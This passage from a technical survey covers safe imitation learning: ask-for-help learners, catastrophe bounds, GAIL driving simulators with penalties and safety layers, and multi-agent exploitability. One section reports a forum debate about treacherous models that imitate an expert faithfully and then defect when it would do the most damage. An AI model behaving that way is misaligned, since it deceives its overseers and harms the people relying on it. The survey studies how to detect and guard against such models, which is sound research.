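3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
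4. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the remaining probability, it asks the expert, who chooses the action.

In the drug example, suppose the list contains two models with equal weight, "alternates" and "tosses a coin every day", and α is 0.001. On the first day both models assign each drug a probability of 0.5, so the learner picks one at random without asking the doctor, say A. On the second day, the first model assigns A a probability of 0 and B a probability of 1, while the second assigns 0.5 to each. The lower of the two probabilities is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the learner gives B half the time and otherwise asks the doctor, who also gives B. Each answer doubles the weight of the correct model relative to the other. After ten answers, which take about 20 days, the coin model's share has fallen to 1/1,025, which is below α, so it drops out.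 From then on the learner alternates without help, and the patient has never had the same drug twice in a row.

Cohen and colleagues ran a larger simulation, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. A recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent's recommendation has the feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves for good if the recommendations so far fit some other pattern more than 100 times as well as the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the learner asked for help with about 4 per cent of requests.

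### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

If the true model of the expert has prior weight w, the probability that the learner ever drops it is at most α/w. In the restaurant simulation, α was 10⁻¹⁴, so with equal prior weights this probability is at most about 5 in a billion.

As long as the learner keeps the true model, the minimum in step 3 for each action is at most the expert's probability of that action. If the learner asks with probability θ, its total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the expert's. These factors multiply over a whole history, so if the asking probabilities along a history add up to 10, for example, that history is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the expert.

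If the expert never does something, the factor multiplies zero. The learner can do it only after dropping the true model, so the probability that it ever does is at most α/w, however long it runs. This bounds the probability of the event directly, without converting from occupancy.

The result is much weaker for events that the expert makes very unlikely but not impossible. Let p be the probability that a bad event B happens within t steps under the expert. The theorem states that

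P(B happens and the true model is never dropped) ≤ t²s / ( log x − 3 log log(1 + x^{1/3}) )³

where x = t²s / (27p), s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), and |A| is the number of actions. As p goes to zero, so does the bound, but only as fast as a power of its logarithm. In the drug example with t = 100, s is 1.2 × 10¹¹. Bringing the bound below 1 per cent would require p to be less than about 10 to the power of −214,000. The theorem therefore establishes that unlikely events stay unlikely in the limit, without giving a usable number. The proof runs into the problem that the amount of asking is bounded only on average. A rare event may consist of exactly those histories in which the learner asks far more than usual.

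Cohen and colleagues also bound how often the learner asks. The expected sum of θ³, where θ is the probability of asking at a given step, is at most s over all steps. The learner may keep asking forever, but it must ask less and less often. If it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be finite, and it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million. In the restaurant simulation s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help predict the 487 questions the learner actually asked. Making α ten times smaller lowers the bound on the probability of dropping the true model tenfold, but raises the limit on asking a thousandfold.

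Under the same condition, a third result bounds the reverse KL divergence between the learner's histories and the expert's. The bound on the total divergence grows with t^{2/3}, so the divergence per step goes to zero. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen was asked how much data would bring the total down to a chosen level, and he replied that no amount of data brings his bound to zero.

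All of this assumes that the true model is on the list. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They also give no general advice on choosing α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below w, and w is unknown. The results about events also require that neither the environment nor the expert reacts differently depending on who chose an action. Finally, the expert must be available at any moment and able to take over safely. A doctor choosing between two drugs can do this, but a supervisor called in as a car leaves the road may not be able to.

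Computation is also a limit, because the learner has to track a weight for every model on the list, and the rule in step 2 can retain up to 1/α of them, or 10¹⁴ for the α used in the simulation. The restaurant problem was manageable because its 531,441 models break down into 12 independent features with three options each. For a richer list, such as all programs that run in linear time, the algorithm is computable in principle, but nobody could run it at a useful scale.

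### Wrong models that wait

Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2021), presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the worry that a training process may select a model with aims of its own. Such a model could predict the expert perfectly for years, then make one false prediction when acting on it would do the most damage. A learner that trusted only its single best model would have no protection against this. Cohen's learner would detect that the true model's prediction was different and ask the expert what to do.

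Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a hard case. There are N models, one of them true, and N decisions. At one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous action. At every other decision, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. One model always differs from all the others, and the learner can't tell whether that model is the true one, so it has to ask N times. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and 1/w could be astronomically large for a detailed model of a person.

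Cohen agreed, and added that his proven bound was worse still, but he found the case far-fetched. He argued that most wrong models would make mistakes early and quickly lose their weight. After that, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of the true model's prior weight to that of the treacherous ones. He expected this ratio to be favourable, because a treacherous model should be more complex, as it has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano wasn't persuaded, because a program that generates the right answer indirectly can be shorter than one that states it outright. If models are a trillion bits long, he argued, it wouldn't be surprising if the true one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, this would multiply the number of questions by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

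Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different rule for when to ask an expert who always gives the same answer to the same question. It assumes a known limit ε on the combined prior weight of all harmful models. The learner acts alone only if the models favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model favours the other. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/w. With ε = 0.01 and w = 0.001, this is about 15 or 20. Christiano accepted that the rule solved the problem for such experts, but thought ε/w might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also pointed out that efficient learning systems will probably run one model most of the time, so running many for comparison could multiply the computation needed for every decision. And he asked whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

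Another participant in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian assumed the whole problem away. The participant withdrew the objection after someone replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, not the model it selects, but still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways real training departs from Bayes' rule. This seems the more serious gap, because a neural network trained by gradient descent keeps one set of weights and no ranked list of candidate models over which to take a minimum.

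Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, have since answered six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one about deceptive models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that in reinforcement learning the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" can fail for capable enough systems, and propose replacing it with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

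### Total risk without Bayesian inference

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for a guarantee that doesn't need a prior or a list of weighted models. In their setting, the reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these rewards is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps, and the agent's regret is the expert's probability minus its own.

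Most online learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero, which is far too weak for irreversible events. If the risk of catastrophe is 1/√T at each of T steps, the average risk goes to zero as T grows. But at T = 10,000 the risk is 1 per cent per step, and the probability of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total risk in excess of the expert's to go to zero.

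They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the expert never would. Two further assumptions make it possible. The first is that the set of policies the expert might have is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For example, there may be a limit on how many mistakes a good learner makes before it has learned any policy in the set. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. Using the expert's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Under these conditions, their algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking both go to zero. The algorithm never has to observe the risks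 themselves, which is realistic because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened.

The second assumption is demanding near a sharp boundary. Suppose the middle of the ledge is 10 centimetres from the edge. Going straight is perfectly safe in the middle and fatal at the edge, so L must be at least 10 per metre. To be sure that borrowed advice adds no more than a one-in-a-thousand risk, the robot would then need advice from a point within a tenth of a millimetre of its own position. Plaut and colleagues let the distances come from any description of the situation, and their algorithm doesn't require the value of L, but there must be some description in which situations that look alike are equally safe. The algorithm must also be given the set of policies that contains the expert's, so a version of Cohen and colleagues' first assumption remains.

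*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its state is close to one in which it has already received relevant advice, and asks for help otherwise. The paper considers a sum of losses as well as a product of survival probabilities. The sum suits irreversible harm that builds up without any single catastrophic step, such as wear on a machine or damage to a habitat.

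## Simulated driving: collisions, added penalties and safety layers

The tests on walking robots reported average rewards, which don't show how often a robot fell. Researchers who apply GAIL to driving usually measure collisions, time spent off the road and emergency braking directly. Most of them want realistic simulated drivers to act as the surrounding traffic in tests of autonomous cars. People rarely crash, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car leaving the road or recovering from a near-collision.

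### One learner in recorded traffic

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained driving policies on recordings from two Californian highways. Each dataset covers 45 minutes of traffic, from free-flowing to fully congested, measured ten times a second. In the simulator, the learner controlled one randomly chosen car while the others repeated their recorded movements. Its input was 51 numbers: eight for the car and its lane, 40 for distances and relative speeds along 20 simulated laser beams, and three flags for colliding, leaving the road and reversing. Kuefler and colleagues left out the car's previous action because policies that received it relied on it too heavily, like the learner that kept braking because it had just braked.

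The researchers trained GAIL and behavioural cloning each with two kinds of network, one without memory and a recurrent one, which carries over information from earlier steps. They also tested an older cloning method, a policy that drew every action from the same bell curve regardless of traffic, and a controller with hand-written rules for keeping its distance and changing lanes. Each model drove 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times.

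Kuefler and colleagues charted the event rates and reported that, apart from the hand-written controller, GAIL had the lowest collision and off-road rates. Cloning was more accurate for about the first two seconds, but then its errors accumulated. The recurrent GAIL policy came closest to the human drivers on every measure except hard braking (more than 3 m/s²), which it rarely did. Rare hard braking isn't necessarily a good sign, because the bell-curve policy never braked hard and often crashed as a result.

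The measured collision rates are probably too high for every model. The hand-written controller should never collide, yet it crashed about as often as recurrent GAIL. Kuefler and colleagues suspect this happened because the recorded cars ignored the car being tested, except to brake when they were about to hit it from behind.

Survival bias may also have helped GAIL, as it may have on Hopper. The reward was −log D, which is never negative, and a simulation ended as soon as the car crashed, left the road or reversed. The learner could therefore collect more reward by staying on the road, even where the discriminator had learned nothing useful.

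### When every car is a learner

A policy trained in this way has only been trained among cars driven by people. If copies of it drive all the cars, the cars around each one behave slightly differently from human-driven cars, and a small error by one can disrupt those near it. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the same shift between training and use that makes cloning fail.

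Their algorithm, PS-GAIL (parameter-sharing GAIL), trains one policy to drive many cars at once. Each car acts on its own observations, and each update uses the experience of all the cars. Training starts with few cars, adds ten every 200 iterations and ends with 100. In 20-second tests with 100 controlled cars, averaged over 10,000 simulations, PS-GAIL had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than copies of a policy trained to drive a single car. As the number of controlled cars grew, the single-car policy's position errors rose quickly, while PS-GAIL's rose slowly.

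The method assumes that all drivers have the same reward function, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real traffic. It also trains the cars only to imitate, so it doesn't reward them for exploiting one another.

A single policy that imitates many drivers tends towards their average. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on an oval track with four driving styles, including aggressive and passive. GAIL kept to a car's initial style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average one. This could be dangerous if two styles are each safe but a blend isn't, as with the two routes around the obstacle.

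### What a penalty adds

A discriminator trained on crash-free recordings can learn that a collision is unlike human driving, but not that it is worse than other unusual behavior, such as stopping on an empty road, which may be just as rare in the data. An engineer can supply this information by adding a penalty for collisions.

Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added such penalties to PS-GAIL. They call the method Reward Augmented Imitation Learning. It has the same acronym, RAIL, as the risk-averse method of Santara and colleagues but is otherwise unrelated. At each step a car pays the largest penalty that applies:

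| Event | Penalty | In the gradual version, starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R | no gradual version |
| More than 0.1 metres off the road | R | 0.5 metres from the edge |
| Braking harder than 3 m/s² | R/2 | 2 m/s² |

The gradual version starts penalising the learner before the event occurs, which should make it easier to learn what action caused the event. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried values of R up to 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the abrupt version and 1,000 for the gradual one.

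In the obstacle example, a driver who crashed 1 per cent of the time was closer to the expert in Jensen-Shannon divergence than one who never crashed but went left 60 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty of r times the probability of a crash reverses this order once r exceeds about 0.32. The penalty must be much larger if avoiding crashes means giving up one of the expert's routes. A policy that always goes left ranks above the driver who crashes 1 per cent of the time only if r is above 42.

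In their theory, Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the penalised events as forbidden. They prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity and a perfectly trained critic (the counterpart of the discriminator), training converges to the permitted occupancy measure closest to that of the human drivers. The restriction prevents an exact match only if the drivers sometimes enter forbidden states, because the learned policy then leaves out that part of their behaviour. This probably applies to hard braking, which the people in the recordings did more often than GAIL.

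The total penalty also depends on how long each event lasts. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so half a second of hard braking brings a total penalty of 2.5R, while a collision that counts for only one step brings a penalty of R. An engineer who compared only the single-step penalties could accidentally penalize crashing less than braking.

For each setting, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three policies, kept the best and tested it on 30 minutes of traffic not used in training. The penalties reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking compared with PS-GAIL. Lane changes and the time gaps between cars also became more like those of human drivers, although no penalty applied to either. The learner still had to crash in the simulator to receive the penalty for crashing, and it received no penalty for hazards not on the list.

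### Finding safe actions

A penalty discourages crashes, but the policy can still choose any action. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) introduces FAGIL, which adds a safety layer to the policy that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones before the car carries them out.

Let d(s) be a safety cost that is positive in a collision and at most zero otherwise. In their driving test, it is minus the distance to the nearest car or road edge. The danger of taking action a in state s is

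w(s, a) = min over the car's later plans, max over the others' behaviour, max over later steps of: d

An action is safe if w ≤ 0, meaning the car will still have at least one plan that avoids a collision whatever the others do.

No computer can search every plan, so Geiger and Straehle try only an emergency stop and a few evasive manoeuvres as fallbacks. For each other vehicle, they calculate the rectangle it could reach by each moment, given its maximum speed and acceleration. An action is safe if at least one fallback stays clear of all the rectangles. Otherwise, the safety layer treats it as unsafe, even though an untried plan might have worked.

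This test doesn't depend on whether an action appears in the recordings. On the ledge, it would forbid a step off the edge but allow a step into the recess, because the robot can safely stay there. But somebody has to supply a correct model of how things move and a complete definition of a collision.

The car chooses its forward and sideways acceleration from a continuous range, and the computer can check only finitely many actions. Geiger and Straehle therefore divide the range into boxes and use one of two methods to decide whether a whole box is safe:

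- **FAGIL-L** checks the centre of the box. If w changes by at most L per unit of change in the action, a centre with w = −0.5 guarantees safety for all actions within a distance of 0.5/L. They prove that L is at most α · max(1, βᵀ), where α limits how fast d changes between states, β limits how much one step can magnify a difference between states, and T is the number of steps. This can be very cautious. With α = 2, β = 1.1 and 40 steps, the limit on L is about 91, so the safe distance is only 0.0055.
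- **FAGIL-E** checks the corners. This is enough if w is a convex function of the action, because such a function is highest at a corner. Geiger and Straehle prove convexity for linear dynamics, a convex d and plans that don't react to events. Their driving task doesn't strictly meet these conditions, and they conjecture that the proof can be extended.

### Moving unsafe actions into the safe set

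GAIL's policy updates require the probability density of each action the learner takes. A safety layer that replaced every unsafe action with the nearest safe one would leave the replacement actions without a finite density. Suppose the policy draws accelerations uniformly between −4 and 4 m/s², and a car close ahead makes every positive value unsafe. Half the proposed accelerations would then become exactly 0, and a single value with a probability of one half has no finite density.

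FAGIL's layer instead moves whole boxes. It leaves safe boxes alone and shifts each unsafe box onto the nearest safe one, rescaling it if necessary. With boxes 2 m/s² wide, it moves the actions between 0 and 2, and those between 2 and 4, onto the box from −2 to 0. The final density at −1 is then the sum of the original densities at −1, 1 and 3, which is 3/8. At −3 it is still 1/8. In general,

p_safe(a) = Σₖ |det Jₖ(a)| · p(gₖ⁻¹(a))

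where the sum covers every box k that the layer maps onto a, gₖ is the map for that box, and the determinant of Jₖ, the matrix of derivatives of gₖ⁻¹, corrects for rescaling. The drawback is that the layer makes jumps. It leaves a proposal of −0.01 unchanged but turns 0.01 into −1.99, and Geiger and Straehle warn that such jumps may complicate training.

At a later step, there may be no entirely safe box, so the car always stores the fallback from its last safe action and carries it out if necessary. That fallback was safe against everything the other vehicles could do, so it remains safe whatever they actually did. If the car has at least one safe action with a fallback at the start, it will stay safe for the whole horizon.

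The guarantee holds regardless of how well the policy has learned, so it covers even the first training episode, when GAIL would otherwise act almost at random. It requires accurate measurements, correct limits on the other vehicles' movements and an accurate model of the car. It extends past the horizon only if the fallback ends in a state that is safe to remain in.

### Stuck on the side strip

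Training without the safety layer and adding it afterwards would take much less computation. The car would be just as safe, but Geiger and Straehle show that it may imitate the expert badly.

In their example, the expert always follows the car ahead at a constant distance. At each step, a learner trained without the safety layer has probability δ of making the small mistake of accelerating. Its momentum then carries it dangerously close to the car ahead, but it visited this situation in training and has learned to drop back. If an engineer adds the layer after training, it blocks the dangerous approach once the car has accelerated, and the only safe action left is to pull over onto the side strip. The learner never went there in training and hasn't learned to drive back, so it stays there for the rest of the episode.

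With δ = 0.001, the average number of steps spent away from the expert's state is:

| Steps in the episode | No safety layer | Layer added after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 368 |

The last column shows errors compounding as they do in behavioural cloning. The safety layer prevents the dangerous approach, but a brief mistake now leads to a permanent one. If the layer had been active during training, the learner would have reached the side strip then, and the discriminator would have easily distinguished its behaviour from the expert's. The learner could then have learned to drive back or not to accelerate in the first place.

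The general theorem concerns a cost that depends only on the state and lies between 0 and c_max. If a learner trained with the layer has an occupancy measure within total variation distance ε of the expert's, its total cost differs from the expert's by at most 2εT · c_max, which is linear in the horizon T. If a learner comes within ε without the layer and an engineer adds it after training, the difference can be as large as a constant times min(εT², T) · c_max, and is at most 4εT² · c_max/ν, where ν is the smallest share of time the expert spends in any state it visits.

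The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, an expert who always acts safely, and a layer that changes only actions the expert never takes. It also takes ε as given in both cases. The jumps may make training with the layer harder, which could make ε larger in that case.

### The highway test

Geiger and Straehle tested FAGIL on highD, a set of car trajectories taken from drone footage of German highways. They used about 1,500 trajectories of roughly 20 seconds each and kept 300 for testing. As in the 2017 study, the learner replaced one car and the others repeated their recorded movements. The table shows the learner's average distance from the human driver's position over four seconds, and the share of complete drives that ended in a crash or off the road. Each method used either a bell-curve policy or a normalising flow, which can represent more complicated distributions of actions.

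| Method | Distance, bell curve | Distance, flow | Crashes, bell curve | Crashes, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.47 | 0.44 | 13% | 11% |
| GAIL with penalties | 0.48 | 0.53 | 22% | 11% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0% | 0% |
| FAGIL-E | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| FAGIL-L | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

The safety layer eliminated crashes whether or not it was active in training, but it made imitation about a quarter to a third less accurate than GAIL's. Zero crashes in 300 test drives would alone show only that the crash rate is below about 1 per cent, so the stronger claim of safety depends on the proof. Training with the layer made very little difference to accuracy, as expected, because the drives lasted only four seconds and the theorem concerns errors that grow over long episodes.

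Here, penalties left the crash rate unchanged for the flow policy and raised it for the bell-curve policy, contrary to the 2019 results. Geiger and Straehle suggest that their dataset was too small for the penalised method.

Two choices made the test easier. It excluded scenes that were already unsafe at the start, and it removed other cars once they were behind the learner, on the grounds that the learner isn't to blame for being hit from behind. But one of the fallbacks is an emergency stop, which is especially likely to cause rear-end collisions, and the test could not detect them.

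Computation is another obstacle. Finding the safe actions for one state took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is far too slow for a moving car, although Geiger and Straehle expect parallel computation to reduce this substantially. The grid also grows quickly with the number of controls. With ten boxes per dimension, two controls need 100 boxes and six need a million.

### Taking the limit from the expert

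The penalty method needs a weight for each event, and the safety layer needs a strict boundary between safe and unsafe states. In some tasks an engineer can measure a cost, such as the temperature of a battery, without knowing how much of it is acceptable. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, take the limit from the demonstrations by requiring that the learner's expected total cost be no higher than the expert's:

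min over π, max over D and λ ≥ 0 of: E_π[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)] + λ · (E_π[d] − E_E[d]) − βH(π)

Here d is the measured cost and β is the weight of the entropy term. The multiplier λ sets the penalty on cost, rising while the learner's cost is above the expert's and falling while it is below. If the recorded expert never incurs any cost, the learner's cost can't be below the expert's, so λ never falls. Every violation during training then makes the penalty stricter, and it may eventually outweigh imitation.

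Shao and colleagues tested three versions of the method on simulated robots, not on driving. They report that leading imitation methods copied cost-limited experts poorly, and that the version that also tunes λ by cross-validation during training performed best of the three.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so it still allows rare episodes with a very high cost. This is acceptable for fuel consumption but not if one such episode destroys the battery.

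### Errors in what the car measures

A faulty sensor or an attacker who alters the data can also give a policy unfamiliar input while the car is in an ordinary place. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. They compared two networks trained by behavioural cloning with a GAIL-style one. Each received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's path for the next 20 steps. The networks ran live in a test vehicle but did not control it.

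With correct inputs, all three networks had average and final position errors below 0.08. Mohan and colleagues then changed every input number by up to 0.05 in whichever direction increased the error. Changes calculated in a single step raised the final error by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. Changes refined over ten steps often raised the error by more than 5 metres, and in the worst cases by nearly 8. A heading error of 0.05 radians shifts the end of a 20-metre straight path by only about one metre, so the networks must have amplified these small changes.

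The GAIL-style network was slightly less sensitive to the single-step change at some intersections, but not consistently. This is weak evidence about GAIL itself, because the network learned entirely from recordings, using a cloning loss with an added adversarial term. It never acted in an environment, so it could not learn from the consequences of its errors.

Some of the altered inputs were also impossible. Ten of the numbers indicate whether a road user is present and should be exactly 0 or 1, but the attack could turn a 0 into 0.05. Driving would never produce such an input, so neither more demonstrations nor practice on the road would prepare a network for it. A safety layer might not correct the resulting errors, because it calculates its rectangles from the same measurements. An engineer could enlarge every rectangle by the largest expected measurement error, but the car would then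 treat more actions as unsafe.

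## Games in which other players deviate from the demonstrations

In the driving tests, the cars around the learner either repeated recorded movements or imitated people. Real road users have their own aims, and one of them may do something no recorded driver did if it becomes worthwhile. This can put the learner in a state that appears in none of the recordings, even if the learner has acted exactly as the expert would.

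### A discriminator for each player

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extends GAIL to several players. The demonstrations show a group of experts acting together, and each learner copies one of them. Each learner has its own discriminator, because players may have different or even opposite aims. With a single player, the framework reduces to ordinary GAIL.

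Song and colleagues first derived an ideal objective, under assumptions that include a unique equilibrium. Leaving out the entropy term, it is to minimise

Σᵢ ψᵢ*( ρ(πᵢ, E₋ᵢ) − ρ_E )

Here ρ(πᵢ, E₋ᵢ) is the occupancy measure when learner i plays with the other experts, ρ_E is the occupancy measure when all the experts play together, and ψᵢ* measures the difference between the two. Training on this objective would require the other experts to take part throughout. Song and colleagues assume that only recordings of the experts are available, so in their practical algorithm the learners play with one another and match their joint occupancy measure to the experts'.

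They tested it on small worlds of moving particles and on cooperative robot control, and report that the learners earned true rewards close to the experts'. These results show how well the learners do when they play with each other. Neither objective covers a player who departs from the experts' behaviour while the others are learners.

### A guard nobody tests

A visitor and a guard play a game of ten steps, starting with the visitor in the street outside a warehouse.

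| State | What can happen next | Visitor's reward per step | Guard's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | The visitor stays or climbs into the yard | 0 | 0 |
| Yard | The guard raises the alarm, and the visitor is caught, or ignores the visitor, who enters the warehouse | −1 | 1 |
| Caught | Nothing further | −1 | 1 |
| Warehouse | Nothing further | 2 | −2 |

The expert guard would always raise the alarm, so the expert visitor always stays in the street, and both earn 0.

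A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can increase its own expected total reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The two experts' policies form a Nash equilibrium because the visitor would lose 9 by climbing the fence at the first step, and the guard's actions make no difference while the visitor stays in the street. The exploitability of a set of policies, also called the Nash gap, is the most that any one player could gain by changing its policy alone. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise.

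The recordings contain only the street, so they don't determine the learned guard's policy in the yard. The table shows the visitor's total reward against three possible guards.

| Guard's policy in the yard | Visitor stays in the street | Visitor climbs at the first step | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises the alarm (expert) | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always ignores the visitor | 0 | 15 | 15 |

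As long as the learned visitor stays in the street, the learners' joint occupancy measure equals the experts' with any of these guards. Every divergence between the two measures is zero, and testing the learners against each other reveals no problem. But over 100 steps, the visitor could gain 195 from the guard who ignores intruders. The expert guard deterred the expert visitor from entering the yard, so the yard is missing from the recordings, and more recordings of the same two experts wouldn't help.

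### Matching value and limiting regret

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study this problem for a mediator that recommends an action to each player, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers. If all drivers follow the recommendations, closing the value gap is enough. The value gap is how much less reward a driver gets under the learned recommendations than under the expert's. But drivers may ignore a recommendation if another route suits them better. The regret of a set of recommendations is the most any driver can gain by deviating from them, and the regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's.

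With a single player the two gaps are equal, because deviating from a policy just means choosing another policy. With several players, Tang and colleagues split a player's gain from a deviation φ into three parts:

J(σ, φ) − J(σ) = [J(σ, φ) − J(E, φ)] + [J(E, φ) − J(E)] + [J(E) − J(σ)]

J is the deviating player's expected total reward, σ stands for the learned recommendations, and E stands for the expert's. If a visitor climbs the fence in front of the guard who ignores intruders, the sum is 24 − 9 + 0 = 15. Matching the demonstrations controls only the last bracket, the value gap. The 24 comes from the difference between how the learned guard and the expert guard act in the yard.

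Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be as large as H − 2 even when the occupancy measures match exactly. In the game they use for the proof, both players have the same reward, so the deviation benefits both. Exploitability therefore measures the incentive to deviate, which may differ from the harm to others. In the guard game, the players have opposite rewards, so the guard loses whatever the visitor gains.

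They also analyse approximate matching, assuming that the experts spend at least a share β of their time in every state. For cloning, the regret gap is then at most of the order of

εuH / β

where ε is the imitation error and u is the most that a single deviation can cost if the experts carry on afterwards. With ε = 0.001, u = 5, H = 100 and β = 0.01, this is 50. The bound has the same form for inverse reinforcement learning, and in both cases some games reach it. Practice in the environment therefore doesn't bring the improvement it brings with one player, because learners who practise imitating the experts still don't find out what the experts would do after a deviation.

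### Exact and approximate matching

*Matching Multiple Experts* examines when a small imitation error guarantees low exploitability. If the experts visit every state and the learners match their state-action occupancy exactly, exploitability is zero. Both conditions are necessary in general. If the experts don't visit some states, exploitability can be at least 1/(1 − γ) − 1 even with an exact match, which is 9 for γ = 0.9. The proof adapts the game of Tang and colleagues to discounted rewards.

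Matching the experts' states but not their actions can fail even when the experts visit every state. In a three-state example, both experts always choose the same action and earn an average reward of 2/3 per step. Two learners who choose different actions visit each state as often as the experts do, but earn −1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, one learner could gain at least 16.7 by switching actions, where the largest possible gain is 20 for rewards between −1 and 1.

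Real learners match the expert only approximately, and small errors can matter a great deal in rarely visited states. Suppose people sometimes end up in the yard by accident, and the guard spends 0.1 per cent of the time dealing with them. A guard who matched the expert exactly would now raise the alarm. But a learned guard who copies the expert in the street and ignores everyone in the yard has an average error of only 0.002, because the differences in action probabilities add up to 2 in the yard and 0 elsewhere. A visitor who climbs in on purpose still gains about 15.

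The paper also proves that computing the lowest exploitability compatible with a given matching error in a given game is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for these problems. The result holds even when there are only two players, each player chooses once, and all payoffs are known. But it concerns the best case, so it doesn't rule out useful bounds on the worst case.

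The paper derives such a limit for experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is a best response whatever the others do. If n is the number of players and ε is the largest average error of any learner in the experts' states, then

exploitability ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²

For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 4. With γ = 0.99, it is 400, which is useless because no player can gain more than 200. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would require an error below 0.0000025.

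Without dominant strategies, the numerator becomes 2nε + δ(ε), where δ(ε) is the most that a player's best response can differ from its expert's policy when the other players' errors are at most ε. This difference is again an average over the experts' states and can't exceed 2. In the guard game, δ is 2 however small ε is, because a guard with no measurable error can change the visitor's best response from staying to climbing. For γ = 0.9, the limit is then at least 200, which is ten times the largest possible gain.

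Dominant strategies remove the incentive to deviate but don't determine what the learners do in unvisited states. If the warehouse were empty and each step inside lowered the visitor's reward by 1, staying in the street would be the visitor's dominant strategy. Exploitability would then be zero for every learned guard policy, including one under which the guard ignores a person who has climbed in by mistake.

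The paper tests the more general limit in a game of tag on a two-by-three grid with γ = 0.8. It adds 400 different levels of noise to a computed equilibrium and measures how much each player could gain by changing strategy. Exploitability tended to rise with δ and stayed within the limit. But the equilibrium included an entropy term, which made the players try every action with some probability, so the test provides little evidence about states the experts never reach. A stronger entropy term reduced δ, although this doesn't guarantee lower exploitability.

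### What the demonstrations would have to cover

Requiring the experts to visit every state is a strong condition. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) look for a weaker one in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. One expert keeps its policy while the other player switches to any best response to it. The coefficient C is the largest value, over all states, of how often this pair reaches a state divided by how often the two experts reach it.

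If C is infinite, they prove that learning from recordings alone can leave an exploitability of at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities. This result also applies to GAIL, because a learner can only learn the transitions from practice in the environment. Knowing the transitions helped TV-AIL in the trap problem, but here the guard's choice in the yard does not affect the matching loss, because the learned visitor never goes there.

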